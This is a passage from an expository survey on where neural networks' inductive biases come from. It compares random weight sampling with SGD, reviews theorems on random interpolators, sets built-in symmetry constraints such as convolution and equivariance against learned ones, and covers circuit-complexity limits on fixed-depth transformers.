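Guess and check is impractical for much larger training sets. If the outputs were coin tosses, the chance of fitting 32 labels would be one in 4.3 billion. The chance is higher for networks when the labels have a pattern, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of images. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, including one that changes a single weight at a time, and found test accuracy similar to SGD's. According to the slides, this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since a step-by-step search may have its own implicit bias.

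### Training as Bayesian sampling

Guess and check draws from a Bayesian posterior whose prior, P(f), is the probability that random weights compute the function f. Any function that fits the data D has a likelihood of 1, so its posterior probability is

P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D)

where P(D) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. If SGD, run from many random starting points, reached each function with this same probability, it would add no preference of its own.

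Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) that the two probabilities are close and that the optimiser is not the main source of inductive bias. Peleg and Hein object that the calculation relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, so it does not carry over to practical ones. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 paper separates the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve networks that already do. The guess-and-check results fit that division fairly well, with architecture accounting for more of the basic ability to generalise and training for more of the further improvement.

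A linear model shows how gradient descent could beat a random sample even without a better prior. If each weight in the earlier two-weight regression problem has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean given the training example is (1, 2), exactly where gradient descent ends when it starts from zero. A single draw from the posterior also contains a random component at right angles to the training input, so its prediction for the input (1, 0) has mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.9, while gradient descent predicts exactly 1. An overparameterised model has many more directions in which such randomness can remain. Some of SGD's advantage over guess and check may come from leaving this randomness out. If so, averaging the predictions of many guessed networks would recover part of that advantage.

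### Up to 600 training images

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Guess and check is impractical at this size, so they estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. They limited each weight to −1 or 1, but their basic network has 75,958 weights and therefore still has 2^75,958 possible settings.

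They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which moves from one setting to another by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of the number of settings at each combination of accuracies, and raises the estimate for a combination each time it lands there. It always accepts moves to combinations that seem rarer and often rejects moves to ones that seem more common. Once it spends about equal time at each combination, the estimates have the right proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

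Almost all the settings that fit every training image have nearly the same test accuracy, so one chosen at random would almost certainly score close to it. The table compares this accuracy for the basic network with the accuracies reached by SGD and by gradient descent on the whole training set, in per cent. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Data set | Training images | Random choice | Gradient descent | SGD |
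|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient descent's lead over random choice fell from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from about 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. A wider and a deeper network mostly showed the same trend. Pakman and colleagues think the optimiser's preference matters most when data are scarce, and that this reconciles two earlier findings. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images and found a clear advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and a different sampling method. In many of their models, the typical perfect fit generalised as well as SGD's solution or better, although in one of their examples the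 effect disappeared in wide networks.

The trend is less clear if we compare the ratio of errors instead of the gap in percentage points. With 30 MNIST images, random choice makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap on MNIST may therefore be shrinking partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, and we cannot tell from these experiments whether random choice would ever catch up. Networks with two-valued weights need a special training method, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary networks.

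Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the true function as well as the training data, so saying that good solutions take up more space comes close to restating what needs to be explained. They attribute the large volume of good solutions to the network's simplicity bias, which researchers can define without reference to the test data.

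### How wide networks contain narrow ones

Theorems about randomly chosen weights explain where such a bias could come from. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data, generalises well if a narrow teacher network could have produced the labels.

For example, suppose a wide network has ten inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no thresholds, and each of its 11,000 weights takes one of 16 values, including zero. The teacher has the same form but only five hidden units. The wide network computes the teacher's function if five of its units copy the teacher's 55 weights and the other 995 each have an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes 1,050 weights and leaves the other 9,950 free to take any value, because they lead into disconnected units. At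 least 16^9,950 settings of the wide network's weights therefore compute the teacher's function, whereas only one would compute a function that required exact values for all 11,000 weights.

The probability p that random weights compute the teacher's function is therefore at least 16^(−1,050). On average, guess and check draws a copy of the teacher within 1/p attempts, and it stops there at the latest because the teacher fits every training set. In effect, it selects from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before it saw the data. The guarantee for a finite class then applies, with ln(1/p) in place of the logarithm of the size of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε once the number of examples exceeds

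[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For an error of 10 per cent and δ = 0.05, about 29,000 examples are enough in this case. A bound based on all 16^11,000 weight settings would require about 305,000. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove that, beyond this point, the share of networks with high error on new data, among those that fit the training data perfectly, shrinks exponentially with more examples. This in effect proves the volume hypothesis for data that a narrow enough teacher can label without error.

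*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. It assumes that the weights are continuous, the units have smooth activation functions such as tanh, and the training outputs are exact real numbers instead of yes-or-no labels. Each example typically removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit, until only weights that compute the true function remain. The number of examples needed is at most the number of weights, minus the dimension of the set that computes the true function, plus one. For a tanh version of the network above, this gives at most 11,000 − 9,950 + 1 = 1,051 examples, after which a random perfect fit has no generalization error.

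### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails when weights are continuous, because the chance of drawing any exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this problem for ReLU networks by allowing each copied weight to vary slightly. They consider a network with D layers of W units, whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all settings within a fixed range that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. They assume that a smaller network, with d layers of w units, can compute the true function.

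In this construction, w units in each layer carry out the smaller network's computation, with weights close to the original ones. The remaining units have strongly negative thresholds, so they always output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. About wW weights per layer, or wWD in total, must then lie in narrow intervals. These intervals must be narrower when the smaller network is deeper, because small deviations can grow from layer to layer, and this contributes another factor of d. With n clean examples, the error is therefore at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

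If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the large network has about nine million weights, and the construction restricts only about 100,000 of them. The guarantee becomes informative at roughly wdWD = 300,000 examples. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, which here is about W²D² = 100 million, so a bound for the full class would need hundreds of times more data.

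The same rough formula gives w²d² = 900 for the smaller network, and 300,000 is the geometric mean of 900 and 100 million. Random choice in the large network benefits from the simplicity of the true function, but it still needs about 333 times as many examples as a learner restricted to the smaller architecture. A correct hard limit would help a lot here, but setting one requires knowing w and d in advance, while random choice adapts to them.

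Madhow and Wang also let an adversary alter m labels by a bounded amount. They add a narrow spike to the smaller network at each altered example, so that it fits the wrong labels but agrees with the true function almost everywhere else. The error is then of order W(wD + m)d/n. In the example, each wrong label adds Wd = 3,000 to the numerator, so with three million examples, 100 wrong labels would raise the guaranteed error from about 10 to 20 per cent. A network can therefore fit some noise and still generalise without help from an optimiser. But if more than about one label in 3,000 is wrong, the bound is vacuous for this network however many examples there are, and Zhang and colleagues' networks predicted well with far more noise.

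### Where random choice fails

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random choice can do worse than gradient descent. They study matrix factorisation, in which a learner reconstructs a matrix from partial information by writing it as a product of other matrices. Each factor acts as a layer of a network, and the size of the inner dimensions is the network's width. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its rows. For instance, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x) has rank one only when x is 4.

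When the factors are random, each entry of the product is a sum with as many terms as the network is wide. By the central limit theorem, the entries of a suitably scaled product approach independent normal variables as the width grows. In that limit, knowing three entries gives no information about x, so guess and check does no better than a network drawn without using the training data. Gradient descent from small starting weights favours low-rank matrices, so it tends towards x = 4.

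Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so the product is close to rank one, and random choice improves as layers are added. In this small example, any network with a width of two or more can represent every two-by-two matrix, whatever its depth, so widening or deepening it changes which matrices are probable but not the hypothesis space. Only a width of one imposes a hard limit, which forces x to be 4.

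This result is compatible with the guarantees for random choice. The number of examples that Buzaglo and colleagues require grows with the width of the network, as does Madhow and Wang's error bound, so neither result gives a guarantee if the network widens while the training set stays the same. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check fails in that situation. The guarantees also rely on switching off unused units with weights of exactly zero or strongly negative thresholds, and a product of matrices with normally distributed entries has neither.

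The experiments and theorems disagree more about the effect of size on random choice:

| Study | Setting | Wider network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Up to 32 images, two classes | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | 30 to 600 images, two-valued weights | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Falls to chance | Better |
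| Madhow and Wang | Guarantee for ReLU networks | Weaker guarantee | Weaker guarantee |

The last row gives only an upper limit on error, so actual networks could improve with size even as the guarantee weakens. The other differences probably depend on how well the preference suits the task. Depth makes low rank more probable in a linear network, which helps because the true matrix has low rank, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit for digits. Berchenko (2024) argues in *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* that the bias arises through different mechanisms in wide, shallow networks and in deep, narrow ones, but that neither mechanism depends on the optimiser.

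### Architecture or procedure

The argument that the preference comes from the architecture is strongest when a much smaller network can explain the data, few labels are wrong and the number of examples is large for the network's width and depth. Even then, the theorems prove that random choice generalises but don't rule out gradient descent doing better. In Pakman and colleagues' experiment with 600 MNIST images, random choice achieved most of gradient descent's improvement over guessing (65 of 78.5 percentage points), but it made more than twice as many errors as gradient descent.

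Das and colleagues provide evidence from the full CIFAR-10 dataset, where nobody can sample perfect fits at random. They used SGD with a low learning rate (step size) to train nine-layer residual networks that differed only in the scale of their starting weights. All of them reached at least 99.5 per cent training accuracy, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed this difference.

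The architecture was the same throughout, and the starting scale probably had little effect on the prior over functions. These networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer and so cancels most of the effect of weight size on the output. Larger weights still affect training, because a step of a given size changes their direction less. If the prior was nearly the same, the training procedure accounts for most of the 26-point difference between networks that fit their training data almost equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the optimiser hardly matters once data are plentiful, although even the worst of these networks did far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

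Other procedures removed most of the difference. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, left a difference of 4.3 points. SGD with a higher learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.3 points. A well-tuned recipe that also used momentum and altered copies of the images reached 94.2 per cent, with no measurable dependence on the starting scale.

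## Constrained and unconstrained architectures compared

The experiments on optimisers and starting weights kept the architecture fixed. Designers also use the architecture to impose hard limits, most often to enforce a symmetry, such as a cat still being a cat wherever it appears in a photograph. In comparisons with networks that lack these limits, the advantage of a built-in symmetry disappears for photographs when there is enough data, but the results for molecules and materials are more mixed. Some physical laws are still much easier to build in than to learn.

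### How convolution restricts a network

Suppose a layer turns a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image into another grid of the same size. If every output depends on every pixel, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. A convolutional layer keeps only the weights that connect each output to a small window of pixels around it, which leaves about 9,200 if the windows are three by three. The layer also uses the same nine weights for every window, so nine numbers determine the whole layer. Wilson describes a convolutional network as a multilayer perceptron with some parameters removed and others shared.

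Removing the long-range weights builds in locality, because no output of the layer can depend on distant pixels. Sharing the rest makes the layer equivariant to shifts. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x. If the cat moves three pixels to the right, the layer's response to it also moves three pixels to the right. When the output should not change at all, as with the label "cat", the property is called invariance. Any convolutional layer is also one possible setting of the full layer's million weights, so convolution adds no new functions and only excludes some.

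A vision transformer leaves most of this structure to training. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and turned each patch into a vector. The network updates these vectors through attention. Each patch receives a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on the patches' contents, so a patch in one corner can receive information from the opposite corner from the first layer. Learned position vectors mark where each patch came from, but at the start of training they contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

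The network learned part of the locality that convolution imposes. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, and some attention heads in the lowest layers drew mainly on nearby patches.

### Photographs and the size of the training set

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional residual networks on three collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and Google's internal JFT collection (303 million). The transformers were less accurate than the residual networks after training on ImageNet alone, but more accurate after training on the larger collections. When trained on a random subset of 9 million JFT images, a small transformer did much worse than a residual network that needed a similar amount of computation, but it did better when both were trained on 90 million or more.

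The transformers also needed less computation to train, on average between a quarter and a half of what the residual networks took to reach the same performance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

Later comparisons support a weaker conclusion. The residual network was by then a five-year-old design, and researchers had since improved many details of network design and training. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined such improvements in a purely convolutional network, which competed well with leading transformers on several vision tasks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images, a scale researchers had previously reserved for transformers. The table compares their largest network with published transformers,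 using the paper's estimates of each network's training time on the same type of chip.

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy, per cent | Training time, core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280,000 |

The comparison slightly favours the NFNet, which its designers had optimised for this chip. Even so, most of the transformers' earlier advantage disappears. Smith and colleagues see no strong evidence that either type is better when both have similar resources.

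A Bayesian would expect this pattern from a limit that roughly suits the data. Convolution builds in something true about photographs, so the network doesn't have to learn it, which helps when photographs are scarce. With billions of photographs, a transformer can learn it anyway, and the limit does no visible harm to the networks that have it. Small data sets can also be made more useful without a hard limit. *IBiT* (2025) adds learned masks to a vision transformer's attention so that it can approximate convolution, and reports that the transformer can then learn from much smaller data sets.

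### How equivariant trained networks are

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether trained networks with a built-in symmetry satisfy it better than trained networks without it. The Lie derivative measures how quickly a network's output departs from what the symmetry requires as the input begins to shift or rotate. A classifier's output should stay the same when an image shifts slightly, so any change counts as an error.

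In this test of 410 trained image classifiers, more accurate networks had smaller equivariance errors. Among networks of similar accuracy, the errors did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and more flexible ones such as vision transformers, and the transformers were often more equivariant.

This is possible because the guarantee for a convolutional layer covers only shifts by whole pixels, and other parts of the network break it. Most convolutional networks shrink the grid at some layers, for instance by keeping every second value. If a row of pixels alternates between white and black, keeping every second pixel can give an all-white row, and shifting the pattern by one pixel then makes the result all black.

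In this effect, known as aliasing, detail that is too fine for a grid shows up as a false, coarser pattern. When the image moves, this pattern can move by the wrong amount or even in the opposite direction, just as wheel spokes on film can seem to turn backwards. Activation functions also cause aliasing, because bending a smooth wave creates finer waves that the grid may not be able to represent. Transformers contain many of the same operations, so neither design is exactly equivariant.

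Blurring the values before shrinking the grid reduced a convolutional network's error, but Gruver and colleagues found that larger models, more data and better training methods could reduce it at least as much. Some of those training methods had no obvious connection to shifts.

Convolutional networks and transformers were both less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images unlike anything in their training data. The measure concerns very small shifts, although tests with shifts of up to ten pixels showed similar trends. The usual comparison between the two architectures is therefore between networks that are both approximately shift-equivariant, and training accounts for much of that equivariance in each.

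Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images and fine-tuned it on randomly rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14 per cent of test digits, doing better than four of six networks with built-in rotation constraints, whose error rates ranged from 0.68 to 2.28 per cent. The best constrained network made 40 per cent fewer errors than the transformer, without pretraining on other images.

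### Turning a constraint into a preference

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, devised a way to keep the preference in a constrained network while removing its limit. They replace each constrained layer A with the sum A + B, where B is an unconstrained layer of the same size. The training loss penalises the weights of both, but B much more heavily:

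penalty = ‖A‖²/2σₐ² + ‖B‖²/2σ_b²

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights in A, and σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances of the normal priors on the weights in A and B. In the main experiments σₐ² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1. Training therefore fits as much of the data as possible with A and uses B only for the rest, much as the penalised polynomial uses its higher terms only when the data require them.

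For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and swapping the inputs should swap the outputs. A constrained layer's matrix must have rows (a, b) and (b, a). If the matrix that best fits the data has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2.2), no constrained layer can match it. The combined layer can use rows (2.1, 1) and (1, 2.1) for A, leaving −0.1 and 0.1 on the diagonal of B. The penalty on these two numbers is nearly 200 times the penalty on all of A, so training will keep them only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

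Finzi and colleagues compared this soft model with a fully constrained network and an ordinary perceptron on two simulated physics problems, including a double pendulum. The soft model did nearly as well as the constrained network when the symmetry was exact, and better than both other models when disturbances such as wind made the symmetry only approximate. When they deliberately built in the wrong symmetry, the constrained network could not make accurate predictions, while the soft model matched the perceptron.

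The researchers also applied the method to convolution. The table shows averages over ten runs, with percentage error for CIFAR-10 and mean squared error for the other four data sets. Those four contain tabular data that the researchers arranged as if it were images, so there is no reason for convolution to suit them.

| Data set | Perceptron | Soft convolution | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.6 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
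| Energy | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Fertility | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The perceptron and the soft model can represent the same functions, but the soft model's error on CIFAR-10 is 25 points lower. Making the constraint hard lowers the error by only another 0.6 points. A soft preference for convolution therefore provides almost all of its benefit on this task without excluding any function.

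Even a soft bias can make a good solution harder to reach, and the soft model did not always overcome an unhelpful one. Its average error on the energy data was nearly twice the perceptron's, although the results varied widely between runs. Finzi and colleagues also used it to predict the movements of simulated robots from 50,000 recorded steps. After 100 steps, its relative error was lower than a perceptron's for a swimming robot (2.75 versus 3.9 per cent) but higher for a four-legged one (20 versus 16 per cent). In a separate experiment on learning to control robots, it made training unstable for the humanoid.

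Another way to soften a symmetry is to leave the architecture unchanged and penalise violations in the output. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) applies this method to particle jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator. The physics obeys Lorentz symmetry, the symmetry of special relativity, but the detector data do not obey it exactly, so an exact constraint would be wrong. Glowacki trained a transformer with 1.26 million parameters on 200,000 jets, with and without a penalty for changing its output when the particles underwent a Lorentz transformation.

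On the kinds of jet used in training, accuracy was about 94 per cent with or without the penalty. On jets from a different but similar particle, average accuracy rose from 76.6 to 78.4 per cent with the penalty. On jets from a very different particle, both versions performed close to chance. The benefit is small and was measured over only three runs of each version, but it appears on inputs that the training data did not cover, where a preference should matter most.

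### Symmetry at scale in physics and chemistry

Hard constraints are more likely to help with physical systems, which often have exact symmetries, than with photographs, whose symmetries are only approximate. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how simulated objects move and collide. The laws of motion are the same in every position and orientation, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene. One transformer had this symmetry built in, and the other was a standard design.

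In one study, the training data ranged from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, each representing one face of an object's surface. With few distinct examples, the equivariant model did better than the unconstrained one. Augmenting the data with random shifts and rotations largely closed this gap if training went on long enough.

They then gave both models practically unlimited data and varied the computation from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. The equivariant model's error was lower by a similar factor at every budget. This is evidence that hard limits can matter even when data are plentiful. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant model may need fewer training steps to find the right hypothesis because it starts from a smaller set.

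The equivariant model's advantage depends on whether training is measured in operations or in running time. Brehmer and colleagues counted the theoretical number of operations. Running times for the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten, and their equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently, so the standard model might have been cheaper to train on machines rented by the hour.

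AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, uses an unconstrained architecture. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit from equivariant layers and used data augmentation instead. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had built-in equivariance, and Gruver and colleagues counted it among the major successes of equivariant models. AlphaFold 3 also changed many other parts of the system, so its success shows that a leading system can do without the constraint, but does not show what effect removing the constraint had.

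The most detailed case for and against constraints comes from interatomic potentials, functions that give the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Researchers use them to calculate the forces on the atoms and simulate how a material behaves. Networks learn these functions from computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculations. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of each training structure a network would need to learn each physical property from examples. The estimate assumes that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångströms (a hundred-billionth of a metre).

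| Property | Copies needed | Practice in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide changes nothing | About a million | Almost always built in |
| Relabelling 30 neighbouring atoms changes nothing | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 | Almost always built in |
| Rotating the structure changes nothing | About 20,000 | Built in or learned |
| Inverting the structure through a point changes nothing | 2 | Built in or learned |
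| Forces conserve energy | No simple set of copies | Built in or learned |

The figure for rotations comes from a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms, the distance within which other atoms matter most to one layer of the network. Dividing its surface of about 200 square ångströms into squares 0.1 ångströms wide gives 20,000 orientations. Large data sets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so they supply some of these examples without rotated copies. No comparable variety in the data could cover 3 × 10^32 orderings, so even models that researchers call unconstrained keep the limits that would be infeasible to learn.

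Bigi and colleagues trained a transformer without the rotation constraint on large collections of materials. They conclude that such models can be both faster and more accurate than constrained ones when data are plentiful, although they often need more passes through the data to learn the symmetries. In October 2026, *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* extended the same architecture to properties that change direction as a molecule turns. According to the paper, exact equivariance requires more computation as the symmetry of the predicted quantity becomes more complex, so a hard limit can use computation that might otherwise go into a larger model or more training.

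*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether to build equivariance into models or let them learn it. It says that equivariant networks are more data-efficient, but that models without the constraint may need less compute and be easier to scale.

### Where hard constraints do better

Conservation of energy is the clearest example of a physical law that small errors can break. If a network predicts the energy and the forces are computed as its derivatives, atoms that move around a loop and return to their starting points gain no net energy. Some networks predict the forces directly, which makes them two to three times as fast, but these forces may not be the derivatives of any energy function. Atoms can then gain a little energy on each trip around the loop, and the errors build up over a long simulation. *Six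 Open Questions* warns that such models can make simulations unstable and calculations of atomic vibrations less accurate, and recommends energy-based models where physical consistency is essential.

Bigi and colleagues argue that users can repair most of these faults after training. A simulation can use the fast direct forces for most steps and the energy-conserving ones for the rest. Averaging predictions over a grid of rotations reduces the symmetry error. When the set of transformations is small, averaging over all of them removes the error entirely. For example, the average of a network's outputs over all four quarter-turns of an image is the same whichever orientation the image starts in. This amounts to imposing the hard limit on the predictions instead of on the training.

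Without such a repair, learned symmetry remains approximate. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compared a network with exact rotation equivariance to an unconstrained perceptron. With augmentation, the perceptron matched the equivariant network's task performance but never became exactly equivariant. When the training data covered only some of the rotations, scaling up did not close the gap in either performance or equivariance. Examples from one range of angles, however many, do not determine the correct output at other angles, but the equivariance constraint does.

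Hard constraints can also guarantee that every prediction is valid. Liao (2025), in *Tree-Preconditioned Differentiable Optimization and Axioms as Layers*, studied networks that predict how often people will choose each option from a menu. If every person has a fixed ranking of the options, the frequencies must obey certain inequalities. For instance, adding tea to a menu cannot make more people choose coffee. Liao added a final projection layer that replaces the network's output with the nearest set of frequencies that satisfies all the inequalities. Gradients pass through this layer during training, so the rest of the network adapts to it.

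The test used eight options, which give 1,024 frequencies to predict, and only 256 training examples. A second network had no projection layer, but its training loss included a penalty for violating the inequalities. Its violations fell on the training examples but remained high on new ones. The projected network's violations were about 10^−16 on both, which is the level of computer rounding error, and its test error was orders of magnitude lower.

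This result strongly supports hard limits under favourable conditions. Liao generated the correct answers with another network that ended in the same projection, so they were guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. The experiment also compared only two models. Projecting the penalised network's finished predictions would have made them valid too, and could not have increased their squared error, because the allowed set is convex and contains the correct answers. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from training with the constraint.

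Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, shows the importance of choosing the right constraint. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only after much more training. Yildirim trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The constrained version rescales its internal vectors to length one after each step, so it can store information only in their direction. Trained networks tend to solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles, which requires only direction.

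A standard network took an average of 54,160 epochs to generalise. A constrained network took about 2,480, and its accuracy on new examples rose with its training accuracy. The same constraint also sped up generalisation on modular multiplication more than tenfold.

Yildirim then tested both networks on combining two rearrangements of five objects. The order matters, since swapping two objects and then moving all five along one place gives a different result from moving them first and then swapping. Networks that solve this task use more complicated structures than a circle. The standard network generalised in eight of ten runs. The constrained network fitted every training example but did not generalise in any of its ten runs, even after 100,000 epochs.

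### What else changes with the constraint

A constraint can affect which functions a network can represent, which it tends to learn, and how easily it trains. Any of these effects could have contributed to the failure on rearrangements. The constrained networks were flexible enough to fit the training data, and Yildirim does not claim that a sphere is fundamentally incompatible with the task. The networks may have been able to represent the right function, but training may have had difficulty finding it.

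The results for addition also depended on the learning rate. Raising it sixfold cut the standard network's training time from 54,160 epochs to 7,800 without changing its hypothesis space. The constrained network's time also fell, to about 820 epochs, but its advantage shrank from roughly 22-fold to less than tenfold. Someone comparing the networks at a single learning rate could therefore attribute gains to the constraint that come partly from faster training.

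A fair computing budget for comparing the two architectures is hard to define. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments on colliding objects, the equivariant transformer used about 61 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for the standard one. Two models with equal computation therefore had different sizes or saw different amounts of data. The best division of computation between model size and training length also differed between the two. The standard model had some constraints too, since it ignored the order of its inputs and moved each object as a rigid whole.

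A constrained architecture can also have preferences largely unrelated to its constraint. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tabular data on subjects such as airline delays as images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks still generalised, with informative guarantees, although the data had no spatial structure for convolution to exploit. The success of convolutional networks on photographs may therefore be partly due to a more general preference for simple functions, as well as to locality and shift equivariance. In the soft convolution results, an ordinary perceptron usually did better on such tables, which suggests that this preference is not specific to convolution.

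Soft convolution and the perceptron are the closest to a controlled comparison here because they share a hypothesis space, but they train differently. When a layer is the sum of a constrained part and an unconstrained part, a gradient step moves both, so the layer's weights move at least twice as fast in directions that respect the symmetry as in those that break it. Some of the 25-point improvement on CIFAR-10 could come from this difference in speed instead of the penalty, though both are preferences that leave the hypothesis space unchanged.

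## Proven limits on transformers and failures to learn within them

Designers choose constraints such as shift equivariance, but networks also have limits that nobody chose. The best-studied case is the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in one pass can carry out only a bounded number of sequential steps, regardless of its width or the amount of training data. This bound is the best evidence that hard limits matter in large networks. But transformers also fail at tasks well within their limits, and the two kinds of failure can look the same in a model's outputs.

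### What universal approximation leaves open

Universal approximation theorems, which date from 1989, state that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided the layer is wide enough. They seem to rule out interesting limits. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites them for the view that most networks can approximate most functions.

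These theorems fix the number of inputs and let the network grow, while theorems about the limits of transformers fix the number of layers and let the input grow, so the two do not conflict. With an alphabet of 60 symbols, for example, a large enough network could store the right answer for every list of ten symbols, but it would have to store about 6 × 10^17 answers, and they would be useless for a list of eleven. A language model has to handle inputs of many lengths with the same weights, so the theorems about growing inputs are more informative for most purposes. They are still an idealisation because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, real models accept inputs only up to some large fixed length.

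### Wide but shallow computation

Attention lets each position in a transformer draw on thousands of others at once, but it cannot use results computed at other positions in the same layer. If each step of a task depends on the result of the previous step, the transformer can complete only a limited number of steps per layer. A longer input adds more parallel computation but does not add layers.

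Many tasks that people do step by step can be done without a long sequence of steps. A person might count along a list of 1,000 bits to check whether it has more ones than zeros, but a single average is enough because the order of the bits does not matter.

In circuit complexity, a Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it leaves the circuit. The class TC0 contains the tasks that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length n grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. The smaller class AC0 has no majority gates. The class NC1 lets the depth grow in proportion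 to log n, but each gate reads at most two inputs. Every task in TC0 is also in NC1.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 if it stores each number in about log n bits, where n is the input length. Proofs of this kind replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages n numbers, which takes majority gates. The whole circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant. If each number has a fixed number of bits instead, the transformer cannot count over long inputs and is limited to AC0.

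*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that constant-depth transformers stay within the same classes even if their width grows as a power of the input length. Overparameterisation in the usual sense of more units per layer therefore does not remove this limit. The limit is still broad, since TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting.

### Sixty rearrangements

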